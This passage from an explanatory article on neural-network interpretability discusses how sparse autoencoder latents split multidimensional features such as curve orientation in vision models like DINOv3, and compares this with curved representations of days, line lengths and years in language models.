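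Dividing a feature among several latents matters when someone wants to edit it. If a curve's orientation lies exactly between two of the eight latents, both have a value of 0.54. Setting one to zero leaves a curve of about half the strength, turned by 22.5 degrees. To remove the curve, a researcher would have to find the whole family of latents.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to find such families by looking for latents that are active together more or less often than their connections to other latents would explain. This recovered known groups for temperature and colours, and worked better than comparing dictionary directions. But they regard it as an unreliable workaround, because many latents contribute to more than one concept.

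An ordinary dictionary can still be useful. If its reconstruction is accurate, the shape must still be there, spread across several latents, as Goodfire argues in defence of the method. Some tasks also tolerate a fairly rough reconstruction. When Fel, Jacobs and colleagues degraded DINOv3's activations, classification and segmentation hardly suffered until about a fifth of the variance was gone, although depth estimation was more sensitive. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun concede that assuming that features are single directions has worked quite well for autoencoders and keeps the computation easy. One direction may be enough to tell whether a classifier relies on graffiti, but the assumption causes more trouble for anyone counting the network's features.

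The evidence against single directions also comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Thomas Fel and Ekdeep Singh Lubana co-wrote the studies of blocks, DINOv2, autoencoder designs, matching pursuit and concept manifolds. Independent tests would be valuable, particularly of the claim that most visual features have two to four dimensions.

### Language models have the same problem

Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, in the right order. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a forum post, argues that the order is the important part, because superposition doesn't explain why neighbouring days have neighbouring positions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that a language model represents the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve, with separate features covering overlapping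 stretches of it. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found some latents that respond to the last digit of a year and others that respond to the decade.

Single directions may still describe images less well than text. Almost every image patch has a position, an orientation and some lighting, while many words have nothing to do with dates or quantities. But none of these studies uses the same method to measure how common multidimensional features are in vision and language models. *Structuring Sparsity* suggests that blocks may be the wrong unit for language and video, where the order of events matters, so a fair comparison might need a different design for each kind of model.
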